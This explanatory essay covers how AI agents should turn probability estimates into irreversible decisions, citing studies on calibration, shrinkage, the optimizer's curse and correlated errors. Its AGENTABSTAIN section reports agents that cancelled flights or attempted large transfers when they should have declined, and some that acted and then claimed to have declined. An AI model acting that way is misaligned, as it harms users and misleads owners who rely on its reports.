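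In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Bradley-Terry training in which the scores are a model's probabilities for the outcomes of an action. A judge who knows what happened picks whichever of two described outcomes is closer to it. An outcome that never happens can therefore win because it resembles what did happen.

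In a made-up example, deleting a storage volume does no harm 99% of the time, destroys needed data 1% of the time, and never causes a third outcome, a brief interruption. When the deletion does no harm, an interruption is closer to the truth than data loss is, so the interruption wins 99% of its comparisons with data loss. When data are lost, an interruption is closer to the truth than "no harm" is, so it wins 1% of its comparisons with "no harm". If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best are about 98% for no harm, 2% for the interruption and 0.04% for data loss. The score for data loss is about a twenty-fifth of its true probability, even though the judge answered every question correctly.

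Shi and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. They ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew the exact probability of each of 12 outcomes. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on these probabilities. On new layouts of the same kind, its estimates of the chance of a hazard (touching the object or dropping the cube) were off by 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a judge's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry method moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs. Adding more comparisons didn't help, because those wrong probabilities are the ones that best satisfy the method's training objective. Another method that used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule kept the misplaced probability at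 or below 1.4 points.

The next test used a fixed threshold that the researchers had chosen for the original model, assuming that a hazard does three times as much harm as a successful push does good. The robot pushed only if the model estimated the chance of a hazard at 0.23 or less. After Bradley–Terry training, it wrongly refused to push in about 13% of all cases, up from 1.7%. Compared with the method that used the judge's rule, it lost 3.2% of the value of one successful push per decision. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the loss, because the model still ranked the pushes well by risk. This is Elkan's remedy of keeping the ranking and finding the threshold by experiment. But the experiment needs records of actual outcomes, which are scarce in the situations where developers use comparisons.

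At that threshold the distortion made the robot too cautious, mainly because much of the misplaced probability went to physically impossible outcomes that counted as hazards. When the researchers excluded those outcomes, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average loss per decision fell below 1% of the value of a success. When a hazard was nine times as bad as a success was good, the distorted model sometimes beat the accurate method because its inflated estimates acted as an accidental safety margin. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the distortion can also make hazards look too unlikely, but the storage example shows that it can in principle.

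The experiment covers one very small model from 2024 and one simulated task, so it doesn't show that current chat models have distorted probabilities. Developers usually train chat models on comparisons between answers, not between outcomes of an action. Anyone who trains a model as the experiment did should still check its probabilities against actual outcomes, because agreement with a truthful judge doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right.

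### Small models that contradict their own estimates

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the stakes change the probability a model states and, separately, how often the model's action contradicts that probability. It tested six small open models: Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and Qwen3.5 (2B, 4B and 9B).

The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. The researchers turned ten records from each dataset into short descriptions. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must estimate the probability that the student drops out. The researchers asked for this estimate five times, without mentioning any payoffs, and took the average as the model's reference belief. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same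 description and a decision to make. In the student's case, the penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out. The model stated the probability again and chose an action.

Under the one-decision rule, the student's threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.091. Five pairs of costs gave thresholds of 0.909, 0.833, 0.5, 0.167 and 0.091. The researchers presented each pair in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet, a trade and a ratio of losses. All eight versions had the same threshold, which no prompt mentioned. With two repetitions, there were 16,000 decisions for each prompting method.

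The payoffs carried no information about the student, but they changed the stated probabilities a great deal. When the models answered directly, the typical shift was between 0.16 and 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Step-by-step reasoning or a worked example did not reliably reduce the shift, which then ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. These figures don't show the direction of the shift. An upward shift of 0.16 would raise a volume's estimate from 0.83 to the storage threshold, while a downward shift of the same size would make the agent archive everything.

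The models' decisions also often contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. This happened in a quarter to a half of direct answers, for instance when a model put the student's risk at 5% and then chose to intervene. Larger models were hardly better. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to between 5% and 8% for the three most capable models, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The smaller models still contradicted their stated probabilities in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with reasoning or a worked example.

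Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on correct decisions. The target for each case was the model's own reference belief and the action it implied. They left some subjects and some kinds of framing out of the training to see what carried over. The table shows the results for models trained to answer directly.

| Problem | Before training | After training | Unfamiliar subjects | Unfamiliar kinds of framing |
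|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action contradicts the stated probability | a quarter to a half of decisions | less often for every model | no more than 3 points worse than familiar subjects | 16% to 43% of decisions |
| Payoffs shift the stated probability | by 0.16 to 0.24 | by 0.02 to 0.12 | two to three times the shift for familiar subjects | at most 0.02 more shift |

Training therefore fixed much of both problems, but the improvements did not carry over fully to new cases. A model that learned to apply payoffs in one set of framings could do so for new subjects, but often not when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form. Models that learned to keep their estimates steady did so in new framings, but less well for new subjects. An owner who wants a small model to make storage decisions should test it on storage cases, with the payoffs worded as they will be in use.

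Training on step-by-step calculations gave the most consistent decisions, with errors below 2% for the three most capable models in familiar framings. But in unfamiliar kinds of framing, three of the six models did worse than they had with step-by-step prompts before training. The training did not make the probabilities more accurate, because its targets were the models' own beliefs, so a model can learn to act consistently on a wrong probability.

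In another part of the experiment, half of the cases lacked one or both costs. The researchers replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one stating how many minutes the intervention takes. The threshold depends on both costs, so if either is missing, the model should say which and make no decision. The untrained models, when answering directly, recognised which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but the trained models still misapplied the payoffs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases.

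Results were better when one model checked whether both costs were given and another decided only the cases where they were. The pair responded correctly in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six model sizes. An agent like the one at PocketOS, where nobody had a good value for L, would need such a check before applying any threshold.

The highest threshold in these experiments was 0.909, which allows a 9% probability of failure. The storage threshold of 0.99 allows only 1%, so it leaves much less room for the estimate to shift. Yamin and colleagues did not test larger or closed models, but other experiments have tested some of them in similar ways.

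### How stronger models use their estimates

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models decided whether to test patients for kidney disease, guessed who the werewolf was in a game of hidden roles, and predicted the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, and a model answered 16 questions about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others. Smolin and Wilder looked for a single hidden number per case that would explain all 16 answers, and treated it as the model's degree of belief.

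They could then compare the threshold in the instructions with the degree of belief at which the model switched from one action to the other. The instructions gave thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, stated directly, as penalties for errors, or as a bet. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely, and its behavior changed little with the framing. Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B followed them less closely. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet.

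For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined, which is encouraging for developers who want to use the stated number. But the highest threshold tested was well below the one in the storage case. A threshold of 5% for "this volume is in use" is logically the same as 95% for "this volume is unused", but Li and colleagues found that models don't treat a statement and its negation symmetrically. Good behaviour at a 5% threshold is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour at 95%, and even weaker evidence of good behaviour at 99%.

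A model's stated probability can also leave out some of what the model has learned about a case. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had learned about the patient, also knowing its diagnosis would not help predict whether the patient had the condition.

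In all 16 combinations of task and model, the diagnosis carried extra information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by only 5% to 6% on average, and some of these averages are compatible with no improvement. For Llama 4 Scout, the reduction was 15%. The models could use any payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would follow an owner's threshold. Smolin and Wilder's test of GPT-5.6 Terra provides the newer evidence on that point.

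Barkan and colleagues tested decisions that had consequences within the experiment. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. With these payoffs, the threshold is a 0.5 probability of success. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn about nothing on average. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before deciding on the next.

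GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, down to about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. It still overestimated its chances and had not become better at picking out the tasks it could solve. It made money because it was also averse to risk and turned down contracts that its own estimates favoured, which partly offset its overconfidence. Correcting only the overconfidence would leave such a model too cautious.

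Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that overconfidence caused the poor results. They fitted a separate utility function to each model, so a very risk-averse model could pass their test. Yamin and colleagues found many contradictions in small models, but they used a stricter test, which counted any action that didn't follow from the payoffs in the prompt as an error. An owner who has set a threshold needs the stricter test. The contract experiment also used only one, easy threshold, switched off the models' hidden reasoning, and tested no models newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

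On this evidence, inaccurate estimates are the main problem in stronger models, while small models often misuse their estimates as well. A designer can avoid much of the misuse by following Elkan's advice to keep probabilities and payoffs separate. The model estimates the probability from a prompt that doesn't mention payoffs, and an ordinary program compares the estimate with p*. This keeps the action consistent with the estimate and prevents stated payoffs from shifting the estimate. The model may still guess the stakes from the task, for example if a volume's name contains "production". The program also loses any information that the model's own choice would have added to its estimate, though this seems to be little for strong models. The program will still act on the estimate if it is wrong.

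### Acting first and declining afterwards

None of this helps if the agent considers the risk only after it has acted. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In the first version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The second version contains a single change, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool, that makes going ahead wrong. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

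The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those they should have declined. Liu and colleagues compared the record of each agent's tool calls with its final message in the tasks it should have declined.

| What the agent did when it should have declined | Share of runs |
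|---|---|
| Took no critical action and declined | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but didn't say it was declining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without declining | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last row covers the fewest runs, 115, but is in some ways the worst because it combines damage with false reassurance. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 behaved this way in about one in ten of the runs where the task involved changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

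The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They declined correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it, so missing information was not the usual cause. The models weren't asked for probabilities, so the results don't show whether they misjudged the risk, ignored it or never estimated it. An agent has to estimate p before each irreversible action to apply any threshold, so applying one well depends on how developers arrange the agent's work as well as on how good its estimates are.

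The models tested ranged up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attempted every task once. Newer models won't necessarily do better. Between generations, Claude models improved at declining by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at declining.

To check calibration, an owner has to compare the agent's stated probabilities with outcomes taken from the tool records and the state of the data, not from the agent's account of what it did. In these runs, an owner who counted failures from the agent's final messages would record the cancelled flight as a proper refusal and overestimate the agent's success rate.

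## Correcting the threshold for noisy estimates

Suppose an owner distrusts the agent's probabilities, but she is risk neutral, faces a single decision and can't learn anything more before making it. Her uncertainty about p is then no reason to add a safety margin, such as requiring 0.999 where the payoffs imply 0.99. Only the mean of her beliefs about p matters, however widely those beliefs are spread.

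The proof takes two lines. Because the payoff is linear in p, the expected payoff of deleting is

E[pG − (1 − p)L] = E[p]G − (1 − E[p])L.

This exceeds s when E[p] > (s + L)/(G + L), so the threshold p* stays the same and applies to the mean.

Suppose one agent is certain that p = 0.995 for a volume. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody ever uses volumes of this kind, so that p = 1, and a 10% chance that p = 0.95, which gives the same mean of 0.995. Deleting the volume gains 10 on average if p = 1 and loses 40 on average if p = 0.95. The second agent therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, the same as the first.

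Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, made this argument about health care. A health service might reject a new treatment because its advantage in a trial was not statistically significant. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains that this rejection causes an unnecessary loss whenever the treatment's mean net benefit is positive. The service has to choose one of the treatments now, and which one is current practice doesn't matter.

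*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant. He should still take the first bus, because the only alternative is to toss a coin.

Deleting and archiving differ far more than two buses do, but G and L already account for that difference. An owner who also adds a margin because a wrong deletion is so harmful is therefore counting the harm twice.

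It can also be a mistake to avoid an action just because the agent knows little about it. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a predictor that declines to answer when its *expected regret* is too high. Expected regret is the extra loss it expects compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The agent that is unsure whether p = 1 or p = 0.95 earns 5 on average by deleting. Someone who knew p would delete in the first case, archive in the second and earn 9 on average, so the agent's expected regret is 4. For another volume that certainly has p = 0.97, the expected regret is zero, because the agent already knows that archiving is right. The agent should therefore delete the volume with the higher expected regret and archive the other. Expected regret measures the value of better information, which matters if the agent can check before acting,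 but it doesn't determine whether to delete or archive.

### From a stated probability to the mean

The rule requires the mean of p given everything the agent knows, and a stated probability usually isn't that mean. Suppose an agent assesses a large group of volumes, and a share m of them, the *base rate*, is unused. The volumes' success probabilities p have mean m and variance τ². Each stated probability equals the volume's p plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ².

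A high stated probability may then come from a volume that is safer than average, from a positive error, or from both. The best guess therefore lies closer to the base rate than the stated probability does:

best guess = m + r(stated − m), where r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. The factor r is 1 if the estimates contain no noise and 0 if they are all noise. The agent should delete when the best guess exceeds p*, so the cut-off for the stated probability is

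m + (p* − m)/r.

For example, if m = 0.98 and r = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.98 + 0.01/0.8 = 0.9925. A volume with a stated probability of 0.991 passes the original threshold, but the best guess for its true probability is only 0.9888, so deleting it loses 1.2 on average.

With the same base rate and r = 0.4, the formula gives 1.005, which no probability can reach. A stated probability of 1 gives a best guess of only 0.988. In general, a stated probability can be high enough only if r is above (p* − m)/(1 − m), which is 0.5 for a base rate of 0.98 and 0.9 for a base rate of 0.9.

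Noise can also lower the cut-off. If m = 0.995 and r = 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0.985. Deleting is then the better choice for a typical volume in the group, so the agent needs good evidence to make an exception. A stated probability of 0.987 is weak evidence because it may well come from a negative error. The best estimate of the true probability is 0.991, at which deleting gains 1. An owner who raised the cut-off to 0.999 because of noise would move it in the wrong direction.

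The choice of group therefore matters. Suppose 99.5% of all volumes are unused, but only 90% of those that someone opened in the past month are. If the agent gives a recently opened volume a probability of 0.987 and uses the base rate for all volumes, it would delete the volume. With the base rate for recently opened volumes and the same r, the best guess is 0.9435, and deleting loses 46.5 on average. An agent should use a favourable base rate only for volumes that resemble the ones it comes from. At PocketOS, a base rate for staging volumes would have been dangerous, because the production volume had the same name.

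An owner can estimate m and r from past cases in which she found out whether anybody needed the volume. Suppose volumes given a 0.97 probability of being unused are in fact unused 97.2% of the time, and those given 0.99 are unused 98.8% of the time. The stated probabilities differ by 2 percentage points and the observed frequencies by 1.6, so r = 1.6/2 = 0.8.

The owner may also find from the records that the agent is overconfident on average, as many of the models Barkan and colleagues tested were. The owner should then subtract the average error from each stated probability before shrinking it. If the agent's stated probabilities average 0.99 in a group where 98% of volumes are unused, the cut-off rises by another 0.01, from 0.9925 to 1.0025, so no stated probability is high enough.

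Averaging several estimates for each volume raises r. With r = 0.4, the error variance is 1.5 times the variance of the true probabilities. The average of four independent estimates has a quarter of that error variance, so r rises to 0.73 and the cut-off falls from 1.005, which no probability can reach, to about 0.994. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the estimates share.

### Limits of the linear correction

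The linear formula is exact if the true probabilities and the errors are both normally distributed, but probabilities near 1 can't be. If p = 0.999, an estimate can be too high by at most 0.001 but too low by much more. The size and direction of the errors therefore change with p in this range, where the storage threshold lies.

Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, distinguish unbiased estimates from calibrated ones. Estimates are *unbiased* if, across all cases with the same true probability, they average to that probability. They are *calibrated* if, across all cases with the same estimated probability, the outcome occurs with that frequency. Shrinkage turns an unbiased estimate into a calibrated one. Aldous and Bruss note that the two properties differ more near 0 and 1, and their models exclude unlikely events with large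 consequences.

A common alternative is to shrink the *log-odds*, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no upper limit. The table applies the same factor r on both scales.

| Base rate m | r | Cut-off, linear | Cut-off, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.9925 | 0.9916 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | none | 0.9965 |
| 0.99 | any above 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

The same value of r represents different amounts of noise on the two scales, so the two columns apply to different problems. Both methods correct the threshold in the same direction. But with a base rate of 0.98 and r = 0.4, one method forbids all deletions and the other allows some, so the owner needs outcomes from volumes with very high stated probabilities to choose between them. The log-odds method also treats a stated probability of exactly 1 as certainty, however noisy the estimates are. That would be a serious mistake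 with a model such as Jev, which rounds to two decimals.

Fitting a curve to ordinary cases and extending it to extreme ones is risky on either scale. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, and fits a straight line in log-odds to their answers. Before the novices saw any AI predictions, the average slope in one group was 0.285, which means their probabilities were much too extreme. If the line held at the extremes, and ignoring the small intercept, stated odds would have to reach about ten million to one before the true odds reached 99 to 1. The line describes how the novices erred over the whole range, but it is unsuitable for setting a cut-off for irreversible actions.

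### The optimizer's curse

Even estimates that are right on average are misleading when an agent uses them to choose its actions. Suppose a thousand volumes all have p = 0.98, so deleting any of them loses 10 on average. The agent's noisy estimates are 0.965, 0.98 and 0.995, each for a third of the volumes, so they average 0.98. Only the estimates of 0.995 clear the threshold, and they are all too high. The agent deletes those volumes expecting to gain 5 on each, but loses an average of 10 on each, or about 3,300 in total.

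Picking the best of several options has the same effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. In an example that *Optimizer's curse* quotes from their paper, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With thirty options, the gap grows to about 2.04.

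In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of the paper's other figures after finding an error in a simulation. In the corrected results, the disappointment still gets smaller as the true values of the options move further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option ranks first.

In the example with three equal options, the curse only makes the agent expect too much, since all the options are worth the same. It does more harm when an agent compares a noisy estimate with a safe alternative whose payoff is known, because the inflated estimate can make the agent act when it shouldn't. It can also change which risky action looks best if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, suppose two volumes come from a group with a base rate of 0.98, and one has a stated probability of 0.999 with r = 0.3, while the other has 0.995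 with r = 0.9. The best guesses are 0.986 and 0.994, so only the second volume is worth deleting.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is what shrinkage does. The prior can come from the group itself, as when the owner estimates m and r from past cases. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, its author also used this approach, known as *hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, in a paper co-written a year after Smith and Winkler's.

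After a correct adjustment, the agent doesn't need to adjust further for the number of options. If volumes with a best guess of 0.992 are unused 99.2% of the time, and the same holds for every other value, then the best guesses are right on average for any set of volumes the agent selects by them. The curse returns if the owner has misjudged m or r, or if the agent selects in a way the correction doesn't account for.

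An agent can clear the threshold without new evidence by asking its model for another estimate whenever one falls short. Suppose each estimate is 0.965, 0.98 or 0.995 with equal probability, and only 0.995 clears the threshold. A single estimate clears it a third of the time, but at least one of three does so 70% of the time. A correction fitted to single estimates is too weak for the highest of three. The agent should average all its estimates or use only the first.

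Over 1,000 deletions, a fairly small error in the estimated probability can turn an expected gain into a large loss. An agent that estimates p at 0.995 expects to gain 5,000. If the true probability is 0.97, the failure rate is six times as high as the agent estimated, and it loses 20,000 on average. A net gain requires fewer than ten wrong deletions, but the agent makes about thirty on average. If failures are independent, the chance of a net gain is below 1 in 10,000.

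### Calibration at the threshold

Developers often summarise calibration with a single figure, such as the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For an agent with a fixed threshold, ranking models by this figure can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 volumes, and the agent deletes those with a stated probability above 0.99.

| | 900 doubtful volumes: stated / true | 100 safe-looking volumes: stated / true | Average calibration error | Total payoff |
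|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.18 | 500 |
| Model B | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.995 / 0.97 | 0.0025 | −2,000 |

Model A's average error is 72 times as large as Model B's, but all of it is on volumes that the agent archives anyway, while Model B's errors are all on the tenth of volumes that the agent deletes.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, point out that a system that does well at one threshold may still do badly at another.

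Estienne and colleagues therefore average performance over the whole range of thresholds, for developers who don't know how much it will harm each user when the system declines to answer. When accepting a wrong answer has severe consequences, they recommend the version of their measure that penalises confident errors most heavily. A storage owner who knows the payoffs can more simply test the agent on past cases, adding 10 for each correct deletion and subtracting 990 for each wrong one.

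Medical researchers call the same calculation *net benefit*. It is the number of patients a doctor rightly treats, minus the number the doctor wrongly treats times the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99 the odds are 99 to 1, so the storage agent's net benefit is its correct deletions minus 99 times its wrong ones, which is one tenth of its payoff.

Vickers and colleagues describe two models that predict prostate cancer, for deciding whom to biopsy. One was better at telling patients with cancer from those without but was somewhat miscalibrated, so doctors could not tell from the usual measures which to use. Neither model had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker, unless the doctor required a cancer risk above 30% before doing a biopsy, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high.

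An agent can also earn a good total with a bad cut-off. Suppose it deletes 900 volumes that each have a true probability of 0.999 of being unused. It also deletes 100 borderline volumes, for which it estimates a probability of 0.991 when the true figure is 0.97. It earns 6,100 overall, and 99.6% of its deletions are correct, but it would have earned 8,100 if it had kept the borderline volumes. An owner should therefore check the volumes just above the cut-off separately, because a small change in the cut-off affects only those.

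Mistakes on borderline volumes also lose the least per volume. Aldous and Bruss show that when an estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the expected loss is (G + L) times the distance between p and p*, so deleting at p = 0.989 loses only 1. If the errors are moderate and the threshold isn't close to 0 or 1, the average loss is roughly proportional to the square of the typical error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The storage agent's losses are much less even, because wrongly archiving a volume loses at most 10 in expectation, while deleting one with a low p can lose up to 990.

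Calibration alone doesn't make an agent useful, either. If 98% of volumes are unused, a model that gives every volume a 0.98 probability of being unused is perfectly calibrated, but an agent with a higher threshold will never delete anything. The model also has to separate safer volumes from riskier ones.

### How many trials are enough?

Establishing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% requires 299 independent trials with no failures. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials would be 0.99^299, or about 0.0495. More generally, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the failure rate, which gives 300 for a rate of 1%. If one failure occurs, the requirement for 1% rises from 299 trials to 473, and if two occur, it rises to 628.

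This test rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% earns 5 per deletion, but it gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% fails the test about a quarter of the time.

Vickers and colleagues found the same problem in a hypothetical 600-patient trial of a cancer model. At a threshold of 10%, the model spared 9 in every 100 patients a biopsy. To show a statistically significant benefit at a threshold of 7.5%, the trial would have needed about 12,000 patients. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably not have been enough. Vickers and colleagues would let doctors use the model while researchers collect more data, if its expected benefit is higher than that of the alternatives.

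By Claxton's argument, a single forced decision should depend on the mean failure probability after the trials. That mean depends on what the owner believed beforehand. If those beliefs are equivalent to having seen n₀ earlier trials with a failure rate of q₀, the mean after n trials with k failures is

(n₀q₀ + k)/(n₀ + n).

This is again shrinkage: the observed failure rate k/n moves toward q₀, with r = n/(n₀ + n).

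| Beliefs before the trials | Failure-free trials needed for a mean below 1% |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely (n₀ = 2, q₀ = 0.5) | 99 |
| Failure rate of 2%, worth 100 trials | 101 |
| Failure rate of 2%, worth 1,000 trials | 1,001 |

With a flat prior, an agent needs only a third as many trials as the confidence test requires, but with strong evidence that similar agents fail 2% of the time, it needs more than three times as many as the test requires. So 300 trials is not a minimum for acting. It is a useful standard when people disagree about the prior, or when a developer must certify an agent for owners who can't examine its history.

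Claxton's argument also assumes that the choice can't wait. A doctor with a patient in the room has to decide now, but the storage agent can usually archive a volume and delete it later. Being able to wait makes further evidence more valuable than in the bus example.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the decisions ahead. Three hundred successful deletions of temporary files provide little evidence about the risk of deleting unlabelled volumes. The owner will overestimate the failure rate if she examines only volumes that somebody complained about. If she counts on complaints to reveal failures, she will miss those involving volumes that people open once a year.

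### Betting less when p is an estimate

An agent that can choose its stake, such as a trading agent, can respond to a noisy estimate by staking less instead of refusing to bet. *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) shows that gamblers who only have an estimate of p should multiply the Kelly stake by a factor k below 1. The smaller stakes did better than the full Kelly stake in the paper's simulations and in data on tennis bets.

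Suppose a bet at even odds succeeds with probability 0.7, but each time the gambler estimates that probability as either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. The correct stake is 40% of his wealth, but he stakes 80% when his estimate is 0.9 and nothing when it is 0.5. Both estimates are equally far from 0.7, but staking 80% does much more damage than staking nothing, and over many bets his wealth typically shrinks by about 3.5% per bet. If he halves every stake, he bets the correct 40% half the time and nothing otherwise, and his wealth typically grows by about 4.2% per bet.

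The reduction is smaller when the estimate is less noisy. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* reproduces Baker and McHale's calculations for an even-odds bet with a 0.7 probability of winning. The best multiplier on the Kelly stake is about one half when the probability estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and close to 1 when the standard deviation is 0.05.

An approximation for bets near even odds explains these figures. Let δ be the true edge, which is the distance between p and the break-even probability of 0.5. Aldous and Bruss give the growth rate as roughly 2aδ − a²/2 when the gambler stakes a fraction a. If his estimate of δ has an unbiased error with variance σ², and he can bet on either side, he stakes k times the Kelly amount 2(δ + error). His average growth rate is then

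4kδ² − 2k²(δ² + σ²),

which is highest at k = δ²/(δ² + σ²). For δ = 0.2, this gives 0.5 when σ = 0.2 and 0.94 when σ = 0.05. *Never Go Full Kelly* gives an equivalent rule of thumb.

But the gambler doesn't know δ, so he has to estimate the multiplier as well. Aldous and Bruss looked at a gambler who bets on one side only and acts on his estimate as if it were correct. In a preliminary study, they found it hard to improve his growth rate by adjusting the stakes.

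A gambler with logarithmic utility should bet the full Kelly amount for their estimate of p if that estimate is the mean of their beliefs. The growth rate for any given stake is linear in p, just like the payoff of a deletion, so only the mean matters. A commenter on *Never Go Full Kelly* raises this as an objection to betting less when p is uncertain. Baker and McHale instead hold the true p fixed and let the estimate vary around it. Such an estimate is unbiased but not calibrated, so it needs shrinking.

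The gambler can correct for a noisy estimate by shrinking either the probability or the stake. Morse shows that the two are equivalent if the gambler moves his estimate toward the probability implied by the bookmaker's odds. At even odds, an estimate of 0.8 leads to a full Kelly stake of 60% of his bankroll. Moving the estimate halfway to 0.5 gives 0.65 and a stake of 30%. If he then halves the stake again because the estimate is uncertain, he corrects for the same noise twice.

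A gambler should shrink his estimate toward the bookmaker's probability only if that probability contains information he lacks. *Never Go Full Kelly* recommends weighting the two estimates by how much each side knows. This also protects against the optimizer's curse, in which the bets that look best to the gambler are the ones where his estimate is most likely to be too high. A trading agent that scans thousands of prices for the best bet has the same problem, and should correct its probabilities before it sets its stakes.

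## Errors shared by many decisions

A *shared error* is a mistake that affects many decisions in a run, so their failures are correlated. Suppose the storage agent assumes that volumes with "test" in their names are unused, but one team keeps live data under such names. The agent will misjudge all of that team's volumes, and estimating each one five times won't help.

Copies of an agent run on the same model, usually with the same instructions and tools. Their answers vary, but if the model learned something false in training about, say, what an access token can do, nearly every copy will act on it.

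Mistakes can recur even when an agent takes notes on them. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a run of 500 tasks in which developers tried to get an agent to learn from its failures. The agent failed 142 tasks. Of these failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, and 17 resembled at least 20 later ones. The developers matched failures by comparing written descriptions of the errors and their causes, so some matched failures may have had different causes.

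In a group of agents, one may also accept another's mistake as fact and build on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so they are worse at catching each other's errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An owner who uses models from several companies may still get shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even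 from different companies.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

The storage agent needs probabilities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in AI models' probability estimates. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. If three forecasts have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging them removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if the errors are independent. The paper cites earlier research for the usual correlation among human forecasters,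 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

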